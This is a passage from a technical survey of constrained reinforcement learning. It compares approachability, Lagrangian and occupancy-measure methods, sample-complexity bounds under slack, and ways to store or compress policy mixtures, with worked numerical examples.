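In the example, the search finds that 0.5 is attainable, that 0.75 and 0.625 are not, and that 0.5625 is. After ten steps the interval is about 0.001 wide. In general, the search takes log₂(L/ε) steps, where ε is the desired accuracy. If the reward ranges from 0 to 100 and an error of 1 is acceptable, seven steps are enough.

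Step 3 needs a definition of "nearly". Miryoosefi and Jin accept a target when the estimated distance is at most 2ε. A feasible target always passes, because the approachability algorithm leaves a distance of at most ε and the estimate adds at most another ε.

An infeasible target can also pass. If m is too high by some amount in the example, the smallest maximum violation is only 0.41 times that amount, because the mixture can split the shortfall between the reward and the first limit. If each extra unit of violation allows 99 more units of reward, a target that is too high by 1 leaves a violation of only 0.01. The published proof therefore relies on an incorrect assumption, that a target 3ε better than the true optimum leaves a distance of at least 3ε. The theorem is still correct, because any mixture that passes is within a small multiple of ε of the allowed set, and its reward is at least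 nearly as good as the best feasible one. But its reward can be much higher than any feasible mixture could achieve, so it is not a reliable estimate of the best feasible reward.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method, also known as the primal-dual method, deals with the reward and the constraints in a single run. Let R(π) be the expected reward of policy π. The method gives each constraint a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, which acts as a price per unit of excess cost. In each round it finds a policy that maximises

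R(π) − λ·u(π),

and then raises the multipliers of the constraints that this policy violates and lowers the others. It keeps each multiplier between zero and a cap U, and returns the uniform mixture of all the policies.

Binary search also uses multipliers, though less directly. Its weight vector includes a weight for the reward constraint, and dividing the other weights by this one gives the multipliers. The Lagrangian method fixes the weight on the reward at 1, so its multipliers may have to be large.

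In the example, the optimal multipliers are 1/0.7, or about 1.43, for the first constraint and zero for the second. A and B both score 0.571 at these values, so the method still has to mix them. If the cap is 1, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.4 even when the first multiplier is at the cap, and raising the second multiplier only increases A's lead. The method then returns A in every round, and the violation stays at 0.3 however long it runs.

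So the cap has to be above the optimal multipliers λ*, and this is where slack comes in. Let R* be the best feasible reward. At the optimal multipliers, no policy or mixture scores more than R*. A mixture with slack ζ and reward R₀ scores at least R₀ + ζ(λ₁* + … + λ_d*). Therefore

λ₁* + … + λ_d* ≤ (R* − R₀)/ζ ≤ L/ζ,

if the total reward is between 0 and L. The even mixture of A and B has a slack of 0.05 and a reward of 0.5, so the middle expression is 0.071/0.05, which is exactly the 1.43 found above. The cruder bound L/ζ is 20.

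A designer who knows only ζ and L has to use the cruder bound, and a high cap U slows the method. With one constraint, the regret of the multipliers is of order UL√T. Dividing this regret by T bounds the loss in reward, and dividing that bound by U − λ* bounds the violation. If U is 2L/ζ, the loss in reward is of order L²/(ζ√T), while the violation is of order L/√T, which does not depend on ζ.

Yu and colleagues replace Slater's condition with a geometric one for problems where the target is a general convex set instead of a list of thresholds. The boundary of the target must cross the boundary of the set of achievable vectors at an angle that is not too small. If they cross at 30 degrees, a mixture at a distance of 0.01 from the target is at most 0.02 from an achievable vector inside the target. If they cross at 1 degree, that distance can be 0.57. A narrow angle lets an algorithm gain a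 lot on the objective with a tiny violation, so their bound on the objective includes a factor of 2 divided by the sine of the angle. The condition excludes targets that the achievable vectors only touch, so ordinary thresholds still need some slack.

### Allowing small violations, or none

Recent papers distinguish two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may lose up to ε in reward and violate the constraint by up to ε. Strict feasibility allows the same loss in reward but no constraint violation. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 measure how much more data the strict goal takes. All three use the Lagrangian method, return a mixture and study a single constraint.

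For the relaxed goal, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* loosens the threshold by raising it by ε/2. Any policy that meets the original threshold then has a slack of at least ε/2, even if the original problem had none, so the cap on the multiplier can be proportional to L/ε instead of L/ζ. The amount of data required no longer depends on ζ.

The strict goal requires the opposite shift, which costs reward. Suppose the threshold falls by Δ. To meet it, one can mix the optimal policy with the policy that has slack ζ, giving the latter a weight of Δ/ζ. This loses at most LΔ/ζ in reward. To keep the loss below ε/2, the paper sets

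Δ = ζε/(2L).

The remaining errors in the constraint must now be smaller than Δ instead of ε, so the estimates must be more accurate by a factor of 2L/ζ. The amount of data needed grows with the square of the accuracy, so it increases by a factor of order L²/ζ².

With an episode length of 100, a slack of 5 and a permitted loss of 1, Δ is 0.025. Ignoring constants, the strict goal then takes about 400 times as many episodes as the relaxed one.

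In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025) find the same pattern for large state spaces, assuming that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in k known features. A generative model is a simulator that the agent can query for any state and action. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) study long-run averages, also with a simulator. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N = 1/(1 − γ) replaces the episode length when later steps are discounted by γ. M measures how long the effects of the starting state can last.

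| Setting | Small violations allowed | No violation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes, learning online | SAL³/ε² | SAL⁵/(ε²ζ²) | L²/ζ² |
| Discounted costs, linear model, simulator | k²N⁴/ε² | k²N⁶/(ε²ζ²) | N²/ζ² |
| Long-run averages, simulator | SAM/ε² | SAM/(ε²ζ²) | 1/ζ² |

The three ratios are the same when the slack is measured as a share of the largest possible cost, which is L in the first row, N in the second and 1 in the third. Each ratio is one over the square of that share, so a slack of 5 percent gives a factor of 400 in all three settings.

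This factor comes from the problem itself rather than from the algorithms. In the episodic setting, the strict rate matches a lower bound from earlier work, and the relaxed rate matches the lower bound for ordinary reinforcement learning without constraints. Adding a constraint therefore requires almost no extra data if small violations are acceptable. Wei and colleagues prove that a factor of 1/ζ² is unavoidable for long-run averages too, although part of their lower bound applies only to methods that sample every state and action equally often. Their upper bound needs an extra assumption about the variance of every policy's returns.

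Liu and colleagues also give explicit constants. Let f be the larger of the planning and estimation errors. If the algorithm loosens the constraint by 2f, the mixture loses at most 4f in reward and violates the constraint by at most 6f. If the algorithm instead tightens the constraint by 4f, and f is at most one sixth of the slack ζ, the mixture doesn't violate the constraint and loses at most 16fN/ζ in reward. Suppose N is 10, so the total reward is at most 10, and f is 0.01. With the loosened constraint, the loss is at most 0.04 and the violation at most 0.06. With the tightened constraint, the loss is at most 1.6 if the slack is 1. If the slack is 0.1, the bound on the loss is 16, which is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible reward.

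These results minimise the amount of data, but the computation can be enormous. With N = 10, f = 0.01 and a slack of 1, the theorem requires 400 million rounds, each of which solves a planning problem on the same stored samples. The online algorithm runs a full series of multiplier updates in every episode. For the strict goal, the number of updates is of order L⁶/(ζ⁴ε²), or about 1.6 billion in the example with 100 steps. These settings are impractical, and the papers' contribution is to show how much information the problem requires.

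The strict algorithms also need a positive lower bound on ζ as an input. When there is a reward to maximise, tightening the constraints too much is no longer harmless, because it gives up reward. "No violation" means only that, with high probability, the expected cost of the final mixture satisfies the constraints.

### Little or no slack

A problem can be feasible without any slack. With thresholds (0.5, 0.5) in the running example, only the mixture that draws A with probability exactly 3/7 meets both limits. A uniform mixture of T policies can match this only if T is a multiple of 7, and even the slightest error in the estimated costs would make the right probability impossible to identify. The approachability bound still applies because it does not contain ζ, so the violation can be made as small as the oracles allow. But the strict goal of guaranteeing zero violation requires an amount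 of data that grows without limit as ζ shrinks, so no fixed amount is enough for every feasible problem.

Tiny slack is especially hard for Lagrangian methods because their multipliers may have to be huge. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) avoids multipliers. Before each episode, its algorithm uses the data so far to find the occupancy measures that could satisfy the constraints, with a generous allowance for estimation error. It then chooses the next policy from this set with a standard online learning step. With high probability, the set always contains every truly feasible policy, including the best one. As data accumulates, the allowance shrinks and the set approaches the set of truly feasible policies.

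If the costs come from a fixed distribution, both the regret and the total violation over K episodes are of order √K, regardless of slack. This holds even for the positive sum, in which staying under the cost limit in one episode does not offset an earlier violation. The best previous algorithm that could also handle arbitrarily changing constraints had a bound of order √K/ρ² or K^(3/4), whichever is smaller, where ρ measures the slack on a scale from 0 to 1. For ρ = 0.1, the √K/ρ² bound is smaller only after 100 million episodes.

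For fixed cost distributions, a 2020 algorithm by Efroni and colleagues already had √K bounds without assuming slack. It solves a linear programme in every episode. In a small synthetic test, Stradi and colleagues found that their own algorithm had about the same regret as this one and less constraint violation. Their algorithm also did better on both measures than a primal-dual algorithm from the same 2020 paper, whose bounds depend on slack. But Stradi and colleagues' algorithm has to optimise over occupancy measures in every episode, with an unknown for each possible transition, so it is hard to use with large state spaces, as Altman's linear programme is.

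Slack matters again when the constraints can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. No algorithm can then guarantee both a vanishing average violation and a reward close to that of the best policy that meets the constraints on average. Stradi and colleagues keep the violation at order √K without any slack, but guarantee only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best unconstrained reward, which is slightly less than 5 percent when ρ = 0.05.

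## Learning from samples and imperfect policy optimisation

The bounds so far are stated in rounds, but an agent that learns by acting can need millions of episodes for a single round. When the transition probabilities are unknown, finding a best response is itself a reinforcement learning problem, and that problem changes whenever the weights change.

Suppose a small problem has S = 10 states, A = 4 actions, episodes of L = 20 steps and three costs, scaled so that each step's cost vector has Euclidean length at most 1. The permitted Euclidean distance is ε = 0.2, or 1 percent of the episode length. Ignoring constants and logarithms, gradient ascent on the weights needs L²/ε² rounds, or 10,000. Solving one weighted problem from scratch to the same accuracy takes about SAL³/ε² episodes in the worst case, or 8 million. Training from scratch in every round would take 80 billion episodes. This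 total grows like 1/ε⁴, so halving the permitted distance multiplies it by 16.

Extra rounds do not shrink the oracle errors ε₀ and ε₁. However, the bound treats ε₁ as a worst-case error, and purely random errors affect the result less. The costs of a single episode may be far from their expected values, but they are right on average, so the errors of different rounds tend to cancel, and their average shrinks like 1/√T, as the regret term does. Miryoosefi and Jin therefore run each policy for only one episode to estimate its costs. The errors would not cancel if they came from a faulty simulator that always errs in the same direction.

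### One optimistic episode per round

Yu and colleagues avoid solving each round's problem separately. In their algorithm a round lasts one episode, and the agent plans with the data from all earlier episodes. Without an opponent, each round has four steps:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the counts of past transitions.
2. Work backwards from the last step. For each state and action, add the weighted cost to the estimated future cost, and subtract a bonus that is large for actions the agent has rarely tried. Choose the action with the lowest result.
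3. Follow this policy for one episode, and record the costs and transitions.
4. Update the weights, either with Blackwell's projection or with a gradient step.

The bonus makes the plan optimistic. In the simpler version of the algorithm, it lowers the estimated cost of an action that the agent has tried t times by an amount proportional to 1/√t. With high probability, the planned cost is then no higher than the true minimum. If the policy's actual cost is much higher than planned, the agent must have visited state-action pairs with large bonuses, and those visits shrink the bonuses.

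The fixed error ε₀ is thus replaced by one that shrinks as the number of episodes grows. In a feasible problem the planned weighted excess is at most zero, so, apart from random noise, the actual weighted excess is at most of the order of the total bonus along the agent's path. For one state and action at one step, the total bonus from n visits is proportional to 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is less than 2√n. There are SAL combinations of state, action and step, and K episodes make KL visits. The sum of these bounds over all combinations is largest when the visits are spread evenly, which gives 2L√(SAK). The average per episode is therefore of order L√(SA/K) times the size of a bonus after one visit.

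The main theorem for problems without an opponent uses a refined bonus and assumes that each cost lies between 0 and 1 at every step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the Euclidean distance from the average cost vector to the target after K episodes is, with high probability, at most

δ + √(d · min{d, S} · L³SA / K),

where δ is the smallest achievable distance. The average is over the costs that the agent actually incurred, so the bound covers the learning period too, although slack in one episode can still offset a violation in another.

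To also minimise an objective, the algorithm keeps a second weight vector for it and plans for a weighted sum of the two. The constraint violation has the same rate as before, but the loss in the objective is larger by the geometric factor described in the previous section.

### Exploring once without costs

Miryoosefi and Jin separate learning about the environment from satisfying the constraints. Their algorithm begins with reward-free exploration, in which the agent collects data without using the costs. The data must be good enough that, for every weight vector of length at most 1, the agent can later compute a policy within a chosen error of the best one. The algorithm then runs as follows:

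1. Explore for K episodes and build a model of the environment.
2. In each of T rounds, use the model to compute a nearly optimal policy for the current weights. This takes no new episodes.
3. Run the policy for one episode and record its total costs.
4. Update the weights by online gradient ascent.
5. After the last round, return the uniform mixture of the T policies.

VI-Zero, an existing algorithm, handles exploration in problems with few states. It ignores the costs and plans to collect as much uncertainty bonus as possible, which leads the agent to the parts of the environment where its model is most uncertain. The planned total bonus from the starting state measures how much uncertainty remains, and VI-Zero returns the model from the episode in which this total was lowest.

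Their main theorem says that exploring to accuracy ε/2 and then running order L²/ε² rounds, up to a logarithm, brings the mixture within ε of the smallest achievable distance. Exploration takes order

min{d, S} L⁴SA/ε² + L³S²A/ε

episodes. In the example these two terms are 480 million and 16 million, compared with 10,000 episodes for all the rounds that follow. One set of exploration data serves every round, so the two numbers add instead of multiplying.

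Exploration and planning do not use the thresholds, so if a designer changes them later, the agent can keep its model and repeat only the 10,000 rounds. However, the agent ignores costs while it explores, and Miryoosefi and Jin note that, unlike Yu and colleagues, they cannot bound the regret during learning. The method is therefore better suited to a simulator than to a physical robot.

The exploration error also does not shrink with more rounds. In the version for games, the distance after T rounds exceeds its benchmark by at most order ε/2 + L/√T, where ε/2 is the exploration error. The L/√T term does not depend on the numbers of states and actions, unlike the corresponding rate of Yu and colleagues, but the agent needs a preliminary phase in which it can control both players.

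Reward-free exploration also extends to problems with too many states to list. If the costs and transition probabilities are linear in k known features, on the order of k³L⁶/ε² episodes are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Miryoosefi and Jin presented this as the first sample-efficient result for constrained problems of this kind.

### Comparing the numbers of episodes

*Constrained Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Concave-Convex and Knapsack Settings* (Brantley, Dudik and colleagues, 2020) had already given a sample-efficient algorithm for general convex constraints. In every episode, that algorithm solves a large convex optimisation problem whose number of variables and constraints is proportional to SAL. The algorithm of Yu and colleagues replaces this with about S²AL basic operations for planning and a small update of the weights.

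The table gives the number of episodes each algorithm needs to reach a Euclidean distance ε in a feasible problem, omitting constants, logarithms and terms that matter less as ε shrinks. The last column is for the example, where cost vectors have length at most 1.

| Algorithm | Cost vectors of length at most 1 | Each cost between 0 and 1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic planning (Yu) | min{d, S} L³SA/ε² | d · min{d, S} L³SA/ε² | 24 million |
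| Reward-free exploration (Miryoosefi and Jin) | min{d, S} L⁴SA/ε² | d · min{d, S} L⁴SA/ε² | 480 million |
| Convex optimisation (Brantley) | d²L³S²A/ε² | d³L³S²A/ε² | 720 million |

The two normalisations differ by a factor of d, because dividing the costs by √d also divides the permitted distance by √d. Brantley and colleagues measured the largest violation, and Yu and colleagues converted that result to Euclidean distance. The first column follows Miryoosefi and Jin, who say the two earlier results would be no better than these figures after conversion, so the comparison may favour the earlier results.

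The omitted terms can matter when ε is not very small. One such term, in the proof by Yu and colleagues, would add about 48 million episodes in the example, twice the figure in the table. All these numbers are worst-case guarantees, and a problem with ten states will usually need far fewer episodes.

### Why min{d, S} appears

The factor min{d, S} comes from using the same data for many different weights. After trying an action t times in some state, the agent estimates the expected future cost by averaging over the t next states it has seen. With cost vectors of length at most 1, the error would be of order L/√t if the future-cost function were fixed in advance. But this function depends on the weights, which depend on the data, so the proof needs an estimate that is accurate for all possible weights at once.

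One way to get this is to place a fine grid on the weights. A grid with spacing r in d dimensions has about (1/r)ᵈ points. Ruling out a large error at every point multiplies the squared error by the logarithm of this number, which is proportional to d. The optimal cost changes only slightly between neighbouring grid points, so the weights in between are covered too. The alternative is to place the grid on the future-cost functions. Each is a list of S numbers, so the factor is S. With 100 constraints and 10 states, the second grid is better and the factor is 10.

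Exponential weights would not remove this factor from the proof, because the number of points in a grid on weights that sum to at most one is also exponential in d. The number of rounds may grow only with log d, but the number of episodes in this argument still grows with d until d reaches S.

Yu and colleagues did not establish whether their upper bound's dependence on d is necessary. For costs between 0 and 1, they obtain a lower bound of order √(dL³SA/K) on the distance by copying a known hard single-cost problem d times. When d is at most S, their upper bound is larger by a factor of √d, but the two bounds match, up to logarithms, in their dependence on the episode length and the numbers of states, actions and episodes.

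### Why the powers of L differ

The simplest bonus allows for the worst case at every step, in which the next state could change the expected future cost by as much as L. The L steps of an episode would then contribute a total variance of order L · L² = L³. But the weighted total cost always lies between −L and L, so its variance is at most L². The variances of the individual steps add up to the variance of the total, so most steps must contribute much less than L².

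Yu and colleagues refine the bonus by using the observed variance of the future cost, which reduces the factor L⁴ in the number of episodes to L³. With an opponent they have to keep L⁴, because the variance depends on a policy that the agent does not know. Miryoosefi and Jin report that the refinement could not be adapted to reward-free exploration either, where the agent does not yet know which weighted costs it will have to plan for. In the example, this factor of L accounts for the whole difference between 24 million and 480 million episodes.

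### Optimisers with a multiplicative error

Both algorithms assume that planning is easy once the agent has a model. This assumption fails for some combinatorial problems, such as finding the lowest-cost tour through a graph, where the best available method may only guarantee a cost of at most α times the minimum. In *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms*, Garber and Massalha (2025) study what a player in a repeated game can still approach with such a method.

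A player whose oracle is correct only up to a factor of α may miss even the target set multiplied by α. Suppose the player's costs are (x, 1), where x can be anything from 1 to 1.5, and the target is the single point (1, 1). An oracle that always returns x = 1.5 is correct up to a factor of α = 1.5. A player who relies on it always gets (1.5, 1), which is neither the target nor the scaled target (1.5, 1.5).

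The outcome (1.5, 1) is still at least as good as (1.5, 1.5) in both coordinates. Garber and Massalha therefore add to the scaled target every vector that is at least as good as some member of it in every coordinate. If the costs are non-negative and the original target is approachable, the player can approach this larger set at the usual rate of 1/√T.

For a CMDP with non-negative costs and ordinary thresholds, the result follows from the earlier proof. If some mixture meets the thresholds c, its weighted cost is at most θ·c, so the oracle's policy has a weighted cost of at most αθ·c. The weighted excess is therefore never positive when an algorithm runs with the thresholds αc, and the usual bound applies to those thresholds. With α = 1.1, the thresholds (0.6, 0.5) become (0.66, 0.55).

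The loss is proportional to the threshold, so a cap of 0.01 on the probability of a crash rises only to 0.011. A designer can also divide the thresholds by α in advance, and if the tighter problem is feasible, the mixture approaches the original limits. A minimum reward fits this form only after one rewrites it as a limit on a non-negative cost, such as L minus the reward.

General games need more computation because the player has to guard against every move the opponent could make. Some weights also give actions negative costs, which the approximation algorithm cannot handle. Garber and Massalha solve this by computing with an artificial point outside the set of possible actions, while playing a real action that is at least as good in every coordinate. Each round runs an inner optimisation with length proportional to T, so T rounds take order T² oracle calls. If the opponent's best move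 is also hard to find, and a second oracle achieves only a fraction β of the maximum, the target grows by α/β and the number of calls to the player's oracle rises to order T³.

This extra work is unnecessary in a CMDP. The inner optimisation searches over the set of the opponent's moves, and its length in the theorem is proportional to the square of that set's diameter. In a CMDP the opponent has only one move, so the diameter is zero and one call per round is enough.

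### Optimisers that sometimes fail

A training run can also fail outright and return a policy with a large weighted excess. Lee and colleagues show that Blackwell's projection strategy tolerates a limited number of such mistakes. If the oracle fails in m of T rounds, the bound 2B/√T becomes

2B√((1 + 2m)/T),

where B is the maximum length of a payoff vector. The average payoff still approaches the original target at a rate of 1/√T as long as m stays fixed, but ten failures multiply the number of rounds required by 21.

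The factor comes from the middle term in Blackwell's proof, which is at most zero when the oracle succeeds. When the oracle fails in round t, this term can be as large as 8B²t, while the ordinary growth is 4B² per round. Over T rounds, m failures therefore add at most 8B²mT to the ordinary total of 4B²T. Dividing by T² and taking the square root gives the bound.

The regret-based algorithms for CMDPs have a better guarantee. Their proof sums the weighted excesses, and with exponential weights a failed round can add at most L to this sum. The sum is then divided by T, so m failures raise the bound on the maximum violation by at most mL/T. For example, ten failures in 1,000 rounds add at most 0.01L. But if training keeps failing in 5 percent of rounds, the bound stays at least 0.05L above zero no matter how many rounds are run.

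An estimated weighted excess well above zero can indicate such a failure, and the algorithm can then train again before updating the weights. But an infeasible problem produces the same signal.

### An actor-critic method for long-run averages

Some tasks, such as controlling a building's heating, have no episodes and too many states to list. *An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2025) extends approachability to such tasks. The agent tries to bring its long-run average reward vector into a target set despite disturbances chosen by an adversary.

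Mannor and Shimkin's earlier method changes direction whenever the process returns to a particular state. With continuous states, such as temperatures, the process may never return to exactly the same state. Misra and colleagues instead wait for it to return to a set of states, and require a minimum number of steps between updates. They assume that the process drifts back towards this set under every policy the agent might use, whatever the disturbance. This assumption keeps the mean and variance of the time between updates bounded while the policy is changing.

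An actor-critic algorithm chooses the policy. The critic estimates long-run values for the current weighted reward and updates them at every step. The actor uses these estimates to improve the policy, but applies its changes only at the end of each cycle. The weights change more slowly than the policy, so the actor has time to adapt to them.

The theorem bounds the distance to the target in the limit by the sum of four errors:

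- the gap between the actor's policy and the best policy of the chosen form for the current weights;
- the failure of policies of that form to satisfy Blackwell's condition;
- the lag between the weights in use and the direction that Blackwell's strategy would choose;
- an error from starting and ending a cycle in different states, which shrinks in proportion to the minimum cycle length.

So the agent can approach a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on these errors. The theorem gives no rate for a finite run. It also does not prove that the actor finds the best policy of its form, and if the actor converges to a poor local optimum, the first error persists.

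Misra and colleagues tested the method on a simulated room of 50 square metres with a heat pump, adversarial weather and changing occupancy. The limits were an average of 0.5 degrees outside the comfort range, 0.03 outside the humidity range, and an energy cost of €0.20 per hour. After 180 simulated days, the averages over 12 runs were 0.524, 0.029 and €0.207, so the method slightly exceeded the temperature and energy cost limits.

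Its mean distance to the target was 0.064, compared with 0.116 for fixed equal weights, 0.209 for Mannor and Shimkin's method with 15 separate learners, and 0.316 for a Lagrangian method. All the learning methods had the same total experience, so each of the 15 learners received only a share of it. The result supports using a single learner when data are limited, at least in this one simulation.

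Reaching the target also depended on the amount of random exploration. With too little, the policy became nearly deterministic before the agent had explored enough, and most runs failed. Too much exploration kept the policy too close to random to reach the target.

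## Storing and using the mixture, and methods that avoid it

A mixture's guarantee holds only on average over the random draw of a policy, which is not enough for some uses. The user also has to store all the mixture's policies, which may number in the thousands. Researchers have therefore looked for smaller mixtures, and for algorithms whose final policy meets the limits on its own.

### What the guarantee means for one episode

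In the two-policy example, the even mixture meets both limits on average, but each episode follows either A or B, and each policy violates one of the limits in expectation.

This is acceptable when the limit applies to a total or a rate over many episodes, such as a fuel budget or the share of customers who wait too long. The agent must draw again for each episode. If an operator draws once and uses the chosen policy for a year, the year's costs will be those of A or those of B. Even with a new draw for each episode, A's share over 100 episodes falls outside the permitted range of 3/7 to 4/7 about 13 percent of the time. Alternating between A and B removes this risk.

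A mixture is a poor choice when a harm must be rare whichever policy is drawn. Suppose the probability of a crash must not exceed 0.01. A mixture meets this limit if it draws a perfectly safe policy 99 percent of the time and a policy that always crashes the other 1 percent. Before the draw, a passenger faces the same risk as with a single policy that crashes on 1 percent of trips, but if the crashing policy is drawn, anyone who knows this also knows that the trip will end in a crash.

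The limit on the average does restrict how often this can happen. Costs are never negative, so if the mixture's expected cost is at most c, the probability of drawing a policy with an expected cost of k·c or more is at most 1/k. In the crash example, the probability of drawing a policy that crashes with probability 0.1 or higher is at most 1/10.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that relying on a mixture can be dangerous for this reason. They add that practitioners usually deploy the final policy of a run instead, although the theory gives no guarantee for that policy.

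### How many policies to store

A uniform mixture may contain as many different policies as there were rounds. ApproPO's cache reduces this number in practice by reusing policies, but Carathéodory's theorem, a result about convex sets, guarantees that d + 1 policies are enough to reproduce the mixture's d expected costs.

Suppose the mixture has more than d + 1 policies, with weights wⱼ and excess-cost vectors uⱼ. Then there are numbers aⱼ, not all zero, for which

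Σ aⱼ = 0 and Σ aⱼuⱼ = 0,

because these are d + 1 linear equations with more than d + 1 unknowns. Changing each weight from wⱼ to wⱼ − s·aⱼ affects neither the total weight nor the mixture's expected costs. We can therefore increase s from zero until some weight reaches zero, delete that policy, and repeat until d + 1 policies remain.

For example, suppose there is one constraint and the mixture has three equally likely policies with costs of 0, 0.4 and 1. The middle policy has the same expected cost as drawing the first with probability 0.6 and the third with probability 0.4. We can delete it and divide its weight between the other two in that proportion, which raises their weights to about 0.53 and 0.47. The expected cost of the mixture is still 0.467.

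If we only need to meet ordinary thresholds, d policies are enough. We can lower all the costs of a feasible mixture by the same amount until they reach the edge of the achievable set, where one fewer policy is needed. If we also want to maximise a reward, the number goes back to d + 1.

Deleting policies in this way requires only their estimated costs, and an algorithm can do it after every round. An approachability algorithm with few constraints therefore never has to hold more than d + 2 policies. But the estimates must be accurate. Miryoosefi and Jin estimate each policy's costs from a single episode and rely on the errors cancelling over many rounds. The errors would no longer cancel in a mixture of three policies. The limit also does not help when there are more constraints than rounds, as in the earlier fairness example with 9,900 constraints and 1,840 rounds.

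Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Policy Efficient Reduction Approach to Convex Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build the deletion into the learning algorithm. They adapt a 1976 method by Philip Wolfe for finding the point of a polytope closest to the origin. Each round has four steps:

1. Find the point p in the target set that is closest to the current mixture's cost vector x.
2. Find a best response for the direction x − p, as in Blackwell's projection strategy, and store it.
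3. Find the weights, possibly negative, that sum to one and bring the weighted sum of the stored cost vectors as close as possible to p.
4. If all these weights are positive, adopt them. Otherwise, move from the old weights towards the new ones until one reaches zero, delete that policy, and go back to step 3.

The method keeps at most d + 1 policies after each round. Cai and colleagues also prove that some problems with convex targets require d + 1 deterministic policies. With two costs, for instance, reaching a target point at the centre of a triangle of cost vectors requires the policies at all three corners.

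In a feasible problem, half the squared distance to the target after t rounds is at most 16Q²/(t + 2), where Q is the maximum length of a cost vector. The paper describes this as a rate of 1/t, but the distance itself falls like 1/√t, as it does for ApproPO. The constant in the distance bound is about 5.7 times ApproPO's, so in theory the method's only advantage is lower memory use.

The method was also more accurate in their tests. An agent had to cross a grid, averaging at most 11 steps in total and at most 0.5 steps in a risky region. One route took 12 steps, none of them risky, and another took 10 steps, one of them risky, so an even mixture of the two exactly met both limits. When an actor-critic algorithm trained the policies, the method stored about two of them throughout, averaged over 50 runs. ApproPO stored roughly ten times as many, and significantly more than two even with its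 cache.

The method also came closer to the target than ApproPO both with policies from tabular Q-learning and with policies from a Q-network trained on 200,000 logged samples. But in the tabular test it made no progress for about 100 rounds, because the point p kept moving while the set of stored policies stayed the same. The test task, with two constraints and a two-policy solution, also suits the method well, and the tests do not show how it performs with many constraints.

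### Turning a mixture into one policy

When the states are few enough to list, a single randomised policy can replace the whole mixture. Let qⱼ,ₕ(s, a) be the probability that policy j is in state s and takes action a at step h, and let qⱼ,ₕ(s) be the sum over actions. The new policy takes action a in state s at step h with probability

Σⱼ wⱼ qⱼ,ₕ(s, a) / Σⱼ wⱼ qⱼ,ₕ(s).

The agent calculates how likely each policy is to have brought it to its current state, and weights that policy's action probabilities accordingly. The new policy and the mixture have the same state probabilities at the first step. If their state probabilities match at one step, the formula makes their action probabilities match too, so their state probabilities also match at the next step. The occupancy measures are therefore equal, and so are all the expected costs.

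Averaging the action probabilities does not work. In the earlier two-step example, A always turns left and B always turns right. If the agent hits a rock whenever its two turns differ, neither A nor B ever crashes. A policy that averages their action probabilities turns each way half the time at both junctions, so it crashes on half its trips. The formula avoids these crashes because only A can have brought the agent to the second junction on the left, so the agent turns left again there.

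Averaging the weights of neural networks can fail even when the networks behave identically. For example, a network that multiplies its input by v and then by w returns the input unchanged both when v = w = 1 and when v = w = −1. Averaging these weights gives v = w = 0, so the resulting network always returns zero.

A correct conversion preserves the expected costs but can change how much the costs vary between episodes. Suppose the one-state example lasts 100 steps, with limits of 60 and 50. Under the mixture, an episode costs either (90, 10) or (20, 80), so every episode exceeds a limit. The converted policy tosses a coin at every step, so the costs are usually close to (55, 45), and only about 13 percent of episodes exceed a limit. In the two-junction example, the first turn determines the second, so the converted policy behaves exactly like the mixture.

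When the policies are neural networks and the states are camera images, no one can list the probabilities in the formula. One can instead run the mixture, record its states and actions, and train a new network to predict the action from the state and step. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, this network would match the policy in the formula exactly.

Small errors can still build up, because an early mistake may affect all the later steps. If the new network's choice differs from the correct one with probability δ at each of L steps, the expected total cost can change by up to δL(L + 1)/2. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 percent, that is about 5 units of cost. The designer therefore has to measure the new policy's costs.

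### Error cancellation and strong violation

Error cancellation occurs when slack in some rounds offsets violations in others. This is harmless in a simulator if the designer wants only the final average, but if the agent learns in the real world, each violation does harm.

Strong violation counts only the violations. Over K episodes it is

maxᵢ Σₖ max(uᵢ(πₖ), 0).

Strong regret does the same for the reward, by adding up only the shortfalls from the best feasible reward. If a policy earns more than this by breaking a limit, the excess does not reduce the regret.

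Some cancellation results from how the designer defines the costs. Sengupta, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation*, describe an agent that alternates between danger zones on its left and right but appears safe on average. This can happen if the constraint applies to the agent's average sideways position. If the cost is instead 1 whenever the agent enters either zone, the policy that enters the left zone and the policy that enters the right zone both have a cost of 1, so nothing cancels.

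Müller and colleagues point out that if strong violation is at most K^α, then at most K^α/ε episodes can violate a limit by ε or more. When α is below 1, the share of such episodes shrinks to zero as K grows. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid all violations from the start, because it has no data showing that an untried action is unsafe.

The exponent of K greatly affects how many episodes a guarantee requires. Ignoring constants, a bound of √K guarantees that at most 10 percent of episodes exceed a limit by 0.1 or more once there have been 10,000 episodes. Müller and colleagues proved the first such bound for a primal-dual algorithm, with an exponent of 0.93, which requires more than 10²⁸ episodes for the same guarantee.

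*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that reduces both strong measures to order √K without optimising over occupancy measures. After each episode, the algorithm uses an optimistic estimate to check whether the policy satisfies each constraint. It sets the constraint's multiplier to zero if so and to (L + 1)/ρ if not, where ρ is the slack. The policy is therefore penalised for every violation but gets no reward for staying far below a limit, which removes the incentive to alternate. The penalty is also large enough to outweigh any gain from breaking a limit. The algorithm needs ρ as an input.

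### Choosing one policy from the run

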